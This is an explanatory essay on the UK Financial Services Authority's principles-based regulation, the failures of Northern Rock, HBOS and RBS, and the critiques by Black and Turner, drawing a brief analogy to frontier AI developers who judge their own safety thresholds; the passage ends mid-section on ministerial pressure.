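# The UK Financial Services Authority's principles-based regulation, its failure in the 2008 banking crisis, and what it implies for frontier AI safety frameworks

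## The regulator and the bank failures of 2007 to 2009

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks, insurers and investment firms in the United Kingdom from 2001 to 2013. It called its approach "principles-based". Where it could, it set broad requirements, such as acting with due skill and care, rather than detailed rules. It left each firm to work out how to meet those requirements. Three large banks failed under its supervision: Northern Rock in September 2007, then HBOS and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in the autumn of 2008. The FSA dropped the label in March 2009, and Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013.

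That order of events may not be enough reason to blame the principles for the failures. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, pointed out in its *Turner Review* (2009) that American supervisors had done no better at preventing failures, even though they kept far more staff inside each big bank and relied more on rules.

### One regulator among three authorities

Until 1998 the Bank of England supervised British banks, while other bodies looked after insurers and the rest of the financial industry. The Bank of England Act 1998 moved banking supervision to the FSA from 1 June 1998 (Rodgers, *The Bank of England Act*, 1998). The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave the FSA its legal basis as the single regulator for financial services. The firms it regulated funded it through fees.

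This arrangement put two different jobs in one organisation. Prudential regulation aims to keep financial firms solvent and able to pay. Conduct regulation deals with how firms treat customers and behave in markets. A bank can have serious problems in one area and none in the other. In his foreword to the Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), Turner wrote that combining the two jobs created a danger that attention would drift away from prudential questions whenever the financial system looked calm.

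Parliament set the FSA four objectives in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*: market confidence, public awareness (public understanding of the financial system), consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. It also required the FSA to "have regard" to seven matters, including the responsibilities of firms' own managers, whether a regulatory burden was proportionate to its benefits, the desirability of innovation, and the competitive position of the United Kingdom. Neither list included financial stability, which Parliament added to the Act as an objective only on 8 April 2010, after the crisis.

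The importance of the omission can be exaggerated, because market confidence is close to stability and the FSA had the job of supervising the soundness of banks under a separate agreement with the Bank of England and the Treasury, the finance ministry. They first published the agreement in 1997 and revised it in March 2006. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (HM Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Services Authority, 2006) made the FSA responsible for authorising and supervising individual firms. The Bank monitored the financial system as a whole, including the payment systems through which banks settle with one another, and would carry out any emergency lending. The Treasury was responsible for the legislation and took no part in the other two bodies' daily work, but only the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister at its head, could authorise a rescue. Officials from all three met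 every month. In an emergency, the Chancellor, the Governor of the Bank and the FSA's chairman would meet in person.

The agreement dividing responsibility for financial stability was meant to avoid duplication and make clear who was responsible for what. The Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding for Financial Stability* (2006), a short notice announcing the revised text, described the 1997 framework as "robust and effective". Three years later, Turner found a gap between the institutions' work. The Bank's staff had analysed risks across the whole system, but no action followed, and the FSA had concentrated on individual firms. Paul Tucker, a senior Bank official whom Turner quoted, called the problem "underlap". The agreement's wording had also loosened. The 1997 text, which Rodgers reprinted, made the Bank "responsible for the overall stability of the financial system", while the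 2006 text said only that the Bank "contributes to" it.

### Two ways for a bank to fail

A bank borrows money, much of it repayable at short notice, and lends most of it out for years. Here is a small invented one, in millions of pounds:

| What the bank owns | £m | Where the money came from | £m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 92 | Customers' deposits | 50 |
| Cash and government bonds | 8 | Short-term loans from banks and investors | 45 |
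| | | Capital (shareholders' money) | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

Capital is the part of a bank's funding, chiefly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before any creditor loses anything. It is different from a reserve of cash, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a bank has £100m of assets, funded by £95m of debt and £5m of capital. House prices fall, borrowers default, and its mortgages turn out to be worth £6m less than it thought. The bank now owns £94m and owes £95m. Its capital is gone and it is insolvent, however much cash it has.

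Now suppose every mortgage is sound, but £20m of the short-term loans fall due this month and the lenders decline to renew them. The bank has £8m in cash and needs £12m more. This is a failure of liquidity, the ability to meet payments as they fall due. The bank can try to sell mortgages, but buyers who know it is desperate will not pay full price. At 80p in the pound, it must sell £15m of mortgages to raise the £12m, and the £3m loss leaves it with £2m of capital. At 70p, it must sell about £17.1m of mortgages and loses about £5.1m, more than its original £5m of capital. A shortage of liquidity can therefore become a shortage of capital within weeks, even if nobody has defaulted on a mortgage.

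A central bank can solve the second problem by lending the £12m against the mortgages and waiting. A loan does not solve the first, because it adds as much to what the bank owes as to what it owns. An insolvent bank needs new capital, and in a crisis the only willing investor may be the state. Outsiders often cannot tell which problem a bank has, and lenders may refuse to renew their loans because they suspect hidden losses.

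International standards before the crisis dealt mainly with capital. The Basel accords are agreements among the central banks and bank supervisors on the Basel Committee, who undertake to apply them in their own countries. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the first accord, of 1988, called for capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. If mortgages carry a weight of one half and cash and government bonds a weight of zero, the invented bank has risk-weighted assets of £46m and needs about £3.7m of capital. Its £5m is nearly 11%, so it meets the standard, but it would still collapse if its lenders withdrew their money.

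The capital a bank needs therefore depends heavily on the weight. If the weight is cut from one half to one fifth, the same bank needs only about £1.5m of capital to support the same mortgages. The second accord, Basel II, dates from 2004. It had three parts, or "pillars": minimum capital requirements, a supervisor's review of each bank's capital and of how the bank assessed its own needs, and public disclosure so that investors could also put pressure on banks. Under its internal ratings-based approach, approved banks could use their own estimates of risk to calculate how much capital they needed.

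The Basel Committee set no global minimum standards for liquidity until Basel III, which it issued in December 2010. The Bank for International Settlements describes one of these standards as requiring a bank to hold enough cash, or assets it can readily turn into cash, to cover 30 days of stress. The invented bank, which has £8m to cover the £20m falling due this month, would fall well short.

### From the principles paper to the end of the FSA

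On 23 April 2007 the FSA published *Principles-based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*. In the press release, which Mondo Visione (2007) published as *UK's Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation*, its chief executive, John Tiner, described more principles-based regulation as "the natural next step". He promised firms more choice over how they met the FSA's requirements, and said the FSA had already been moving in this direction for two years.

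Northern Rock was by then the country's fifth-largest mortgage provider, with over £100bn of assets. It had outgrown its deposits and relied on borrowing from other banks and on selling the mortgages it made. In August 2007 losses on American mortgages made banks wary of lending to each other, and that funding dried up. *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, states that the bank announced on 14 September that it had emergency support from the Bank of England. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew just over £4.6bn within days. It was the first run on a British bank in 150 years, according to the Commons Library (2018).

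The Treasury had few options because British law had no special procedure for a failed bank. Insolvency would have treated depositors like other unpaid creditors and locked them out of their savings for months. The authorities had learned from crisis exercises from 2004 onwards that they needed to decide how to wind up an insolvent firm whose failure threatened the wider system, but the National Audit Office found that the Treasury had not thought the work a priority in good times. On 17 September the Treasury announced a guarantee of Northern Rock's retail deposits. This ended the queues, though depositors withdrew a further £4.4bn by the end of the month. No acceptable private buyer came forward, and the government nationalised the bank on 22 February 2008.

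Turner later judged that Northern Rock failed because it lost its funding, with no solvency problem immediately evident. This was, at least at first, the second kind of failure.

In March 2008 the FSA published a summary of an internal audit of its own supervision of the bank. The press release, which Mondo Visione carried as *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision*, listed four failings, including too few supervisory staff and too little follow-up with the bank's managers about the weakness of its business model. Hector Sants, by then chief executive, accepted that the work had fallen below an acceptable standard. The FSA's board still confirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation", and added that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. After this first of the three failures, the FSA's leaders therefore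 kept the policy and blamed the way staff had carried it out.

The collapse of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in mid-September 2008 nearly stopped banks from lending to one another. HBOS, the UK's largest mortgage lender, had worried the authorities for a year. During the night of 16 to 17 September, it agreed in outline to be taken over by Lloyds TSB. The authorities seem to have been less prepared for trouble at RBS. The National Audit Office's *Maintaining financial stability across the United Kingdom's banking system* (2009) cites internal Treasury papers from the start of October that still rated RBS's capital position as reasonably strong, while noting its growing dependence on short-term funding. Within days, both RBS and HBOS needed emergency loans. Their combined balance sheets were about £3 trillion, more than twice the UK's annual economic output.

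The rescue used both remedies. Emergency lending from the Bank of England to the two banks peaked at over £60bn. Under a scheme that the government announced on 8 October, the Treasury also restored capital by buying new shares. By the National Audit Office's count, it put £20bn into RBS and £17bn into Lloyds Banking Group, the merged Lloyds and HBOS. RBS needed more later, and the National Audit Office's *The first sale of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland* (2017) shows that the usual figure of £45.5bn for its rescue is the total the government put in between October 2008 and December 2009.

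The state's holding in RBS reached 84.4%, and the government sold the last of it on 30 May 2025. Reynolds (2025), a Treasury minister, told Parliament that sales, dividends and fees had brought in about £35bn, some £10.5bn less than the original outlay. Turner thought that most of the cost of the crisis came from the jobs and incomes lost in the recession that followed, and that the direct loss on RBS was a small part of it.

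In October 2008 the Chancellor asked Turner to review the causes of the crisis, and Turner reported in March 2009. He found that the FSA had trusted markets to correct themselves and boards to judge their own risks, and had checked banks' systems and procedures when it should have been challenging their strategies. Politicians and critics called the regime "light touch", meaning that it supervised firms sparingly, but he wrote in the Turner Review that this was "always somewhat of a caricature", because the FSA had always had clear rules and used its powers extensively. In March 2009 the FSA also began calling its approach outcomes-focused instead of principles-based, meaning that it would judge firms by the results of their actions.

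Parliament replaced the FSA with two regulators through the *Financial Services Act 2012*, and the new arrangements were fully in force from 1 April 2013. The Financial Conduct Authority took over conduct regulation, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, within the Bank of England, took over the prudential supervision of banks. In the foreword to the RBS report, Turner hoped that a regulator with only prudential work would stay focused on bank failures even when most of the world thought them unlikely.

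The episode comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence because developers of the most capable systems also write and apply their own safety thresholds, which they publish in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Turner argued that society has an interest in the risks bankers take because the public, as well as shareholders, pays when a bank fails. The same concern arises when an AI developer judges for itself whether a potentially dangerous system is safe enough to release.

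## What principles-based regulation meant

A rule is a requirement specific enough that a firm knows in advance exactly what complies, while a principle is a broad requirement that the firm must work out how to apply. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and drivers can tell from the speedometer whether they are breaking it. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. It takes account of fog and ice, which a fixed limit does not, but drivers have to decide what is reasonable, and a court may later disagree.

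Black, Hopper and Band (2007), in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, compared three ways of getting firms to carry out customers' orders for securities promptly. Julia Black is a law professor at the London School of Economics, and her co-authors worked at the law firm Herbert Smith. Their ratings come out roughly like this:

| Wording | Ease of use | Fit with purpose | Certainty | Scope for evasion |
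|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: complete any order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle: treat customers fairly | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule: the one-day limit, plus definitions and exceptions | Low | High | High | High |

A firm can evade the simple rule by bundling small orders together until they pass 10,000. The rule also requires speed even when a customer would do better if the firm took its time. Definitions and exceptions fix some of these problems, but they always leave gaps for someone to exploit. The principle is much harder to evade, but the firm, the regulator and a tribunal may each interpret "fairly" differently.

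Black (2008) argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that beyond some point, making rules more precise makes them less certain, because a long rulebook has more gaps and contradictions. She wanted regulators to use principles to catch firms that exploit the details of rules, and to add detailed rules where a principle alone gives too little guidance.

### The eleven Principles for Businesses

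The FSA's rulebook, the Handbook, contained eleven Principles for Businesses, and the FSA treated its other requirements as based on them. The online PRA Rulebook, issued by one of the FSA's successors, preserves their wording. Principle 4 reads in full: "A firm must maintain adequate financial resources." Principle 3 required a firm to take reasonable care in running its business, "with adequate risk management systems". Principle 6 required it to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". The others covered integrity, skill and care, market conduct, communications, conflicts of interest, suitable advice, protecting clients' assets and openness with regulators.

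Five of the FSA's eleven Principles concerned a firm's dealings with its customers or clients, and only Principle 4 was directly about staying solvent. In guidance in *PRIN Principles for Businesses*, the FSA said it did not expect to use any Principle against a bank's deposit-taking business unless a breach was serious or persistent and had implications for confidence in the financial system, the firm's fitness or its financial resources.

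A breach also required some fault. A firm did not break Principle 3 simply by failing to control an unforeseeable risk. Private customers could not sue for damages over a breach, but the FSA could punish one. The FSA at first told the industry that it would rarely punish a breach based on a Principle alone. Tiner, then its chief executive, dropped that assurance in a June 2006 speech, which Black quoted in a lecture, *Principles based regulation* (2007).

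The Principles were older than the FSA. Under the Financial Services Act 1986, industry bodies called self-regulatory organisations wrote rulebooks for their own members. The Securities and Investments Board oversaw these bodies, but once it had recognised one, it could not make that body amend a rule and could only withdraw recognition. After long battles over who was in charge, the government changed the law so that the Board could issue principles binding on every authorised firm, and in the early 1990s it issued ten. Black thought their main purpose was to settle this power struggle, and that the advantages of flexible regulation came second.

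### The April 2007 paper and its critics

The FSA already had its principles when it published its April 2007 paper, which proposed relying on them more. Black summarised its four reasons as effectiveness, durability, accessibility and substantive compliance. The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as misselling, the sale of unsuitable products to ordinary customers. Requirements that focused on outcomes would last longer in a fast-changing market. Senior managers and small firms would find principles easier to follow than thousands of provisions. The mass of detail also encouraged firms to follow the letter of the rules while missing their purpose.

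The FSA's argument that principles would work better than detailed rules was weaker than it looked. The FSA wrote that "prescriptive standards have been unable to prevent misconduct", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Principles Based Regulation* (2011). Its examples were misselling and market misconduct, which are matters of conduct regulation, so they give little reason to think that principles would do better at keeping banks solvent. Even for conduct, the failure of detailed rules does not show that broad ones would succeed.

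The FSA also promised a "regulatory dividend" to well-run firms that dealt openly with it. According to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*, it would give more recognition to these firms' own management and controls "in areas such as capital requirements and supervisory intensity". This policy was separate from the change in wording, because a regulator can supervise well-run firms more lightly under any kind of rulebook, provided it can tell which firms are well run.

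The FSA planned to reassess 80% of the rules in its Handbook by the end of 2008 to see which ones principles could replace, according to the trade magazine Compliance Week. It did not commit to deleting a specific number of rules. It was already revising its conduct of business rules, and Investment Executive reported that the new version would be about half as long as the old one.

To calm fears about uncertainty, the FSA told firms they could rely on anything it published. If a firm acted reasonably, in a way the FSA had indicated was compliant, even in a case study on its website, the FSA would not punish it for breaking the relevant rule. Whether to go beyond the minimum was a commercial decision for the firm's managers.

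Many critics in 2007 feared that firms would face more regulation under the new approach. Rachel Kent, a partner at the law firm Lovells, told Compliance Week that the burden would grow because firms would have to write internal rulebooks and other financial bodies would fill the gaps with guidance. She doubted that every small firm would do the work. Her biggest concern was that the FSA would decide in hindsight what a principle had required. Clifford Smout of Deloitte & Touche thought firms might need five to ten years to transform their compliance departments, the staff who check that a firm obeys its regulator. Those departments would have to advise managers on questions of judgment, which they had not been asked to do before.

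Tiner himself called the approach "a rather large act of faith" in remarks that appeared in Advisor.ca's *Principles worth the tough slog*. He conceded that politicians had asked him for evidence that it worked better and that he could not give it.

Some American regulators worried about laxity instead. Black cited Roel Campos of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In March 2007 a newswire quoted him likening the London Stock Exchange's junior market to a casino, though he later said the remark had been taken out of context. In November 2007 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners blamed the American savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders in the 1980s, on a move to principles-based regulation. That objection was much closer to Britain's eventual problem, though the bank run on Northern Rock had already happened by then. Competition between London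 and New York for financial business also influenced the debate, and a report commissioned by New York politicians had recommended copying parts of the British approach.

### The rulebook and the regulator's behaviour

On 11 September 2007, three days before Northern Rock announced its emergency support, the European commissioner Charlie McCreevy told a committee of the European Parliament that "light touch", principles-based regulation was best for finance. He was conflating light-touch regulation with principles-based regulation, which Black treats as distinct.

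She calls principles-based regulation *formal* when principles dominate the rulebook, *substantive* when the regulator behaves in the flexible, purpose-minded way that people associate with principles, and *full* when a regime has both. A regime can have either one without the other. Police may leave a precise rule such as a 70-mile-an-hour limit unenforced, while an officer could closely supervise a driver whose only instruction is to keep to a reasonable speed by sitting in the car.

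Her example of substance without form is the securities regulator of British Columbia. A principles-based law was drafted in 2004 but never came into force, so the regulator changed how it monitored and enforced its existing detailed rules. In accounting, the mismatch was between the label and the rules. After the American energy company Enron collapsed, British accounting regulators escaped much of the political damage partly because they could describe their approach as principles-based. Yet research by David Kershaw, cited by Black, found that the relevant British and American provisions were almost identical.

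Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, added a second distinction based on who is involved. In a *dyadic* setting, the regulator uses principles to influence a firm, while in a *polycentric* one, other bodies help decide what the principles mean, or regulators use principles to guide one another. For example, the FSA cut its money laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry group. Black thought this was an easy cut because the deleted rules had mostly repeated that guidance or existing legislation.

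In her account, substantive regulation has five features, and a regime may have only some of them. One is that the regulator and the firm settle what a requirement means through repeated discussion, looking to its purpose when they disagree. Another is "responsive" enforcement, in which the regulator negotiates first and imposes heavier sanctions if the firm does not improve. If the regulator punished every small misjudgment, firms would demand detailed rules to protect themselves.

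The regulator also focuses on outcomes, which it describes in terms such as fairness or integrity. Numerical targets are less effective because people can manipulate them. Black cited research on British hospitals that met government performance targets in ways that defeated the targets' purpose.

Her fourth mark is a shift of responsibility towards firms, which have to work out what a principle requires of their own business. Neither side is usually happy with this, as firms ask for more guidance and regulators don't want to become unpaid consultants.

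The last is management-based regulation, in which the regulator focuses on a firm's internal systems and checks whether they can deliver the required result. All regulators rely on such systems to some extent, because they cannot be in every firm all the time, but management-based regulation relies on them by design. Black saw an obvious limit to this approach, which is that a firm designs its systems for its own ends, chiefly profit, and if those ends always matched the regulator's, there would be no reason to regulate the firm.

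By the formal test, the FSA's regime mixed principles with detailed rules more than its name suggests. Smout spoke of 8,500 pages of detailed guidance, and Tiner of 9,000 pages of rules. European law limited how far the FSA could cut them. Some European directives also set standards that national regulators could not exceed, which restricted the FSA's ability to add broad principles. In the press release launching the April paper, carried by Mondo Visione, Tiner listed the European Commission's preference for specific rules among the obstacles. But European law also contained broad principles. As Black and colleagues noted, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, a long law on investment business, required firms to act in their customers' best interests. This was effectively a principle, and regulators in different countries could interpret it differently.

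### Ideas that people confuse with it

The FSA also described itself as risk-based, which refers to where a regulator spends its effort. It used a procedure called ARROW to score a firm's risks and help decide how closely to supervise the firm. A regulator could use such scores even if its rulebook contained only precise rules.

Management-based regulation can also exist without principles. In *Process and performance-based regulation*, Deighton-Smith describes "process-based regulation", which requires firms to identify, assess and control their risks, record this work and usually submit it to an audit. The FSA's requirements on conflicts of interest were of this type. A firm had to review its business, find where conflicts might arise and set up measures to manage them. The FSA listed the main points to cover but left the firm considerable freedom over its conclusions.

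Under outcomes-focused regulation, the regulator judges firms by their results. A train operator that must keep delays below a set figure can choose how to do it, but the figure itself is a rule. "Treat customers fairly" also describes an outcome, but much less precisely. The FSA's switch to the outcomes-focused label in March 2009 therefore left open how precise its requirements would be.

In self-regulation, an industry writes or enforces its own requirements, as the self-regulatory organisations did before the FSA. Under principles-based regulation, the FSA gave firms discretion over how to comply but kept the legal power to decide whether they had complied.

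Even an exact rule can rely on firms to assess their own compliance. The Basel minimum for capital is precise, at 8%, but a bank that supplies its own risk estimates affects whether it passes. Replacing principles with numbers would therefore not necessarily have reduced the FSA's dependence on banks.

### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA's showcase for its approach was Treating Customers Fairly, a programme based on Principle 6. The programme is evidence that principles-based regulation need not mean light supervision.

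In July 2006 the FSA defined six outcomes. Customers should be confident that fair treatment was central to a firm's culture. Firms should design products for the people they sold them to, explain them clearly before and after the sale, and give suitable advice. Products and service should perform as firms had led customers to expect, and customers should face no unreasonable barriers when they wanted to switch, claim or complain. The FSA set no measure of success for these outcomes, and Black and colleagues found it unclear how it would judge whether a firm had achieved them or what it would do if a firm fell short.

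The FSA was more definite about the work it expected. Each firm had to decide what fairness meant in its own business, find where it was falling short, draw up a plan, make the changes and monitor the results. Firms had until the end of March 2007 to start implementing their plans. The FSA wrote no new rules for any of this, but it examined every stage of a product's life, including its design, which regulators had largely ignored except in investment funds.

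One problem with this way of working was that it let the FSA change policy without the public consultation and cost-benefit analysis that the law required for formal rules. The FSA could instead widen the meaning of Principle 6 through speeches and discussion papers. Kent asked in Compliance Week, "Are we now regulated by speeches?"

Black's 2008 paper set out seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation, and the FSA's Treating Customers Fairly initiative illustrates three of them. First, a general principle can acquire a very specific meaning inside the regulator that outsiders may not know. Some firms found that supervisors expected "mystery shopping", in which someone poses as a customer, although the FSA had never formally required it. Second, plain language can make communication worse if the regulator keeps adding to it. Compliance staff combed through every FSA speech for hints of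 a change. Third, freedom to choose can produce uniformity. Worried firms bought similar systems from a fairly small group of consultants.

When Black wrote, nobody yet knew whether the programme had reduced misselling. The programme does show that a regulator can supervise closely under a broad principle. But the FSA was scrutinising how firms treated customers, which is not evidence that it looked as hard at how banks funded themselves.

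### Where Black expected trouble

Her other four paradoxes are more relevant to a regulator trying to restrain a bank. She published them in 2008, when she could already learn from the run on Northern Rock.

Principles have little credibility if the regulator never enforces them, but harsh enforcement drives firms to demand detailed rules. Enforcement also depends on political support. When a regulator objects to conduct it has long tolerated, the firm can complain that the regulator is changing the standard retrospectively. Officials who expect no backing from politicians or their own senior managers may avoid that argument.

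Precise rules make it easier to win an argument with a firm's managers, which matters most when the managers are confident and don't want to listen. Black imagined an inspector telling a firm that its fire doors must be a certain size. If the requirement is only for "a safe system of work", the firm can reply that its own system is safe. Compliance officers have the same difficulty with their own bosses, so Black warned that principles could strengthen a compliance department that was already strong and overload a weak one. In a survey by the accountancy firm PwC, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle.

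The ethical paradox is that principles, which the FSA hoped would make firms think about the purpose of regulation, may instead lead them to treat a breach as just another business risk. A firm that cannot be sure what complies may weigh the chance of punishment against the cost of avoiding it. Some consultants recommended doing this. Black feared that managers would ask whether they could get away with something rather than whether it was right. She accepted that this also happens under detailed rules, and thought it unclear whether principles made it worse.

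Black called the last paradox, about trust, the ultimate one. Principles-based regulation can build trust between a regulator and a firm, but it needs a good deal of trust to work. The firm must believe that the regulator will not punish a reasonable interpretation, and the regulator must believe that the firm is trying to meet the purpose of the requirement. Black did not think detailed rules would necessarily avoid these problems. She concluded that the regime could work well only if trust already existed. The FSA was placing a great deal of trust in the boards of banks.

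## Light touch and the trust placed in bank boards

A regulator that trusts a bank's board can supervise it lightly whether the rulebook contains broad principles or exact rules. Callum McCarthy, Turner's predecessor as chairman of the FSA, distinguished light supervision from principles-based regulation in a February 2007 speech, *Financial Regulation* (McCarthy, 2007). Americans were praising British regulation as "principles based" and "light touch", and he called both descriptions myths. He thought "principles based" was half true, since the FSA also had thousands of pages of rules, and "light touch" even less true. He preferred to call it "risk based".

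McCarthy pointed out that the FSA regulated hedge fund managers, which American law did not, and that it had fined Citigroup £13.9m and Shell £17m. But those fines were for market conduct and are little evidence of how closely the FSA watched the solvency of banks. Seven months before Northern Rock announced its emergency support, he cited as an example of sensible priorities that the FSA had spent several years moving resources from supervising banks to supervising insurers.

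### What "light touch" meant

Before the crisis, ministers used the phrase "light touch" with pride. In *Minister Says UK Will Legislate to Protect "Light Touch" Regulation*, Hamilton (2006) explained to American readers that this British term of art meant the government would first ask whether it needed a new regulation and, if it did, would apply it sensitively.

Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, used the phrase about inspections in a speech that HM Treasury released on 24 May 2005. He promised a million fewer business inspections a year, and none without justification: "Not just a light touch but a limited touch." He argued that businesses want to act responsibly and that their reputation with customers and investors influences them more than regulation does. Most of this concerned shops, farms and factories, but he wanted to apply the same thinking more widely to the FSA's work.

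Neither use of "light touch" concerns how precisely a regulator words its requirements, but politicians sometimes conflated light-touch regulation with principles-based regulation. In September 2006 Ed Balls, the Treasury minister responsible for the City of London, credited London's success to "light-touch principle-based regulation", according to White's *Ed Balls on banks*, a hostile list of quotations.

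Turner wrote in 2009 that the FSA had never used the term "light touch" itself, and McCarthy's speech is consistent with that. But this is weak evidence of how the FSA supervised banks, because a regulator can supervise sparingly without using the term, and Turner went on to describe a set of beliefs that would lead a regulator to supervise that way.

### Three beliefs about markets and boards

The Turner Review attributes to the FSA a philosophy that was "sometimes implicit but at times quite overt". It amounts to three premises:

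1. Markets generally correct themselves, and pressure from investors keeps a bank's strategy sound better than a regulator can.
2. Boards and senior managers can judge the risks of their business better than a regulator, and will strike a sensible balance between risk and return if they have proper systems and skilled people.
3. Open, transparent markets and proper sales processes protect customers better than restrictions on products.

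If all three are true, a supervisor should check that a bank has good systems and leave its strategy alone.

The case for trusting markets was that investors have their own money at stake. If a bank takes too much risk, they should sell its shares and charge it more to borrow, which should force its managers to take less. Years of economic calm made this easy to believe, as did the growing practice of packaging loans and selling them to investors, which seemed to spread losses widely. Turner quoted an April 2006 passage in which the International Monetary Fund said that this spreading of risk had helped make banks more resilient.

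The crisis badly damaged this belief. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so the price of a swap on a bank should rise as investors become worried about the bank. Turner told Parliament that the average price for banks kept falling until about June 2007, when it was close to its lowest ever (House of Commons Treasury Committee, *Banking Crisis*, 2009). Two months later, banks became wary of lending to one another. Turner concluded that prices largely reflect herd behaviour. Alternatively, investors may have expected governments to rescue large banks and so worried little about default. On either explanation, supervisors could not rely on the market to warn them.

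Investors' scrutiny still has value. Andrew Lilico of the consultancy Europe Economics warned the committee of "regulatory badging", in which investors stop doing their own checks because they assume a more intrusive regulator has done them. Turner thought this unlikely in practice. The committee was more worried, and said it would be extremely dangerous for the FSA to become the only body responsible for spotting a failing bank.

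Trust in boards had a better foundation, because managers know more about their own bank than a visiting official does. Managers also had a record of success. Mervyn King, the Governor of the Bank of England, imagined how bankers would have answered a worried supervisor before 2007. They would have said that they had cleverer risk assessors than the FSA and had made massive profits for almost ten years, and they would have challenged the FSA to prove that it would all end badly, which the FSA could not do.

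Turner found many cases in which boards had failed to notice or restrain excessive risks. Part-time directors struggled to understand very complex banks in the hours they had, and he stressed the importance of their standing up to dominant chief executives pursuing rapid growth. More expert directors with more time might fix some of this, but they would not remove conflicts of interest, which can lead even a well-informed board to take risks that are bad for everyone else.

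Consider a bank with £5m of capital whose board can choose a strategy with a 90% chance of gaining £2m and a 10% chance of losing £25m. On average the strategy loses £0.7m:

0.9 × £2m − 0.1 × £25m = −£0.7m

But the shareholders can lose only their £5m, so on average they gain £1.3m:

0.9 × £2m − 0.1 × £5m = +£1.3m

If the strategy fails, creditors or taxpayers bear the other £20m. A board that knew these odds exactly and acted for its shareholders would go ahead. King made a similar point to the committee, saying it was hard to see how part-time directors could be expected to prevent a bank from taking lots of risks if doing so was profitable for executives and shareholders.

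The premise about boards therefore contains two claims. The first, that boards know more about their own risks than a supervisor does, is probably still true, although they knew less than the FSA supposed. The second, that a supervisor can rely on boards to choose the right amount of risk, is much harder to defend after the crisis, because it assumes that the bank's interests and the public's are the same.

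McCarthy said in 2007 that the FSA avoided authorising products because doing so would dampen or even stifle product innovation. The FSA tried instead to make customers better informed, and planned to spend £17.1m on financial education in 2007/08, up from £3.6m four years earlier.

The bank failures tested this belief only indirectly. A mortgage for more than the value of the house can suit a well-informed borrower who expects prices to rise, but still be dangerous for a bank to sell in large numbers. Turner considered limiting mortgages relative to the borrower's income or the value of the house, and restricting credit default swaps, but left both questions open.

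More damaging evidence came from a separate scandal over payment protection insurance, which banks sold alongside loans, often to people it did not suit. William K. Black (2015), an American critic of lax bank regulation, quotes Turner's later remarks about it in *The FSA's Defense Against Blair's Attack on it Shows Why the FSA Failed*. Turner thought bank boards must have seen how much of their profit came from this insurance, and feared that they had given the person in charge a bonus instead of asking whether customers needed it. Black regards the whole episode as fraud.

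### Four supervisory habits

Turner traced four habits to these beliefs. The FSA supervised banks one at a time and gave too little attention to the financial system as a whole, which he called a common failing around the world. It checked systems and processes instead of challenging business models. It checked whether senior appointees were honest but left the bank to judge their competence. And it focused more on how banks treated customers than on whether they would stay solvent.

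The FSA's habit of checking systems follows most directly from its trust in boards. After an ARROW review, the FSA sent the bank a programme of actions, mostly about organisation, systems and reporting procedures. According to the Financial Services Authority's report on RBS, supervisors would then ask the bank to confirm that it had carried out the actions, or rely on it to deal with the problem. A supervisor working this way might confirm that a bank had a funding risk committee that kept minutes and reported to the board, but never ask whether it was wise to borrow half its money for a few weeks at a time. The FSA did not see questioning a bank's overall strategy as part of its job.

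The FSA's checks on appointees show how much it left to firms. Senior staff across the financial industry needed its approval, and between December 2001 and the committee's inquiry it received about 51,700 applications. It investigated 616 of them in detail because of adverse information. It refused four, and applicants withdrew another 75. The low refusal rate is weak evidence by itself, since firms may not put forward people they expect the FSA to reject. Stronger evidence comes from Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, who told the committee that the process had focused on probity and had no remit to assess competence. He said the industry had been "very, very clear" in a long debate that firms should judge competence.

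The FSA later began interviewing candidates for senior bank posts. Checking their qualifications would not have been enough, because Turner saw little or no difference in formal qualifications between top executives at RBS and HBOS and those at HSBC and Standard Chartered, which came through the crisis much better.

The FSA's board shared the tilt towards customers. From January 2006 to July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics it discussed related to the soundness of banks. In November 2005 its risk committee considered six main risks. These included small firms, unfair treatment of customers, natural disasters and the effect of terrorism or avian flu on markets, but not the failure of a bank. Board members later said they had discussed the risk of bank failure informally and thought it manageable.

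Not all the failures in Turner's account follow from the three premises. A regulator that distrusted every board could still have examined banks one by one and missed the danger building up across them. Turner also noted that the FSA's prudential specialists were so busy with the Basel II capital rules that they neglected liquidity, a problem that did not necessarily come from the FSA's philosophy.

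The FSA also checked banks less once it trusted them, which made misplaced trust harder to correct. In both 2006 and 2007, it gave RBS the "regulatory dividend", the lighter supervision it had promised to well-run firms, and so had fewer chances to discover that it had misjudged the bank. In its 2011 report, the FSA called the idea flawed and potentially dangerous, because the dividend rewarded banks for cooperation and controls that should have been the minimum.

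### Pressure from ministers

Two days after Brown's speech, the Prime Minister complained about the FSA by name. In *Speech on Risk and the State*, Blair (2005) argued that Britain had become too afraid of risk. His examples included teachers who dared not take children on trips, and an FSA "seen as hugely inhibiting of efficient business" by respectable companies. He thought regulators always err on the side of caution because the public blames them for the dangers they miss and never thanks them for leaving people alone.

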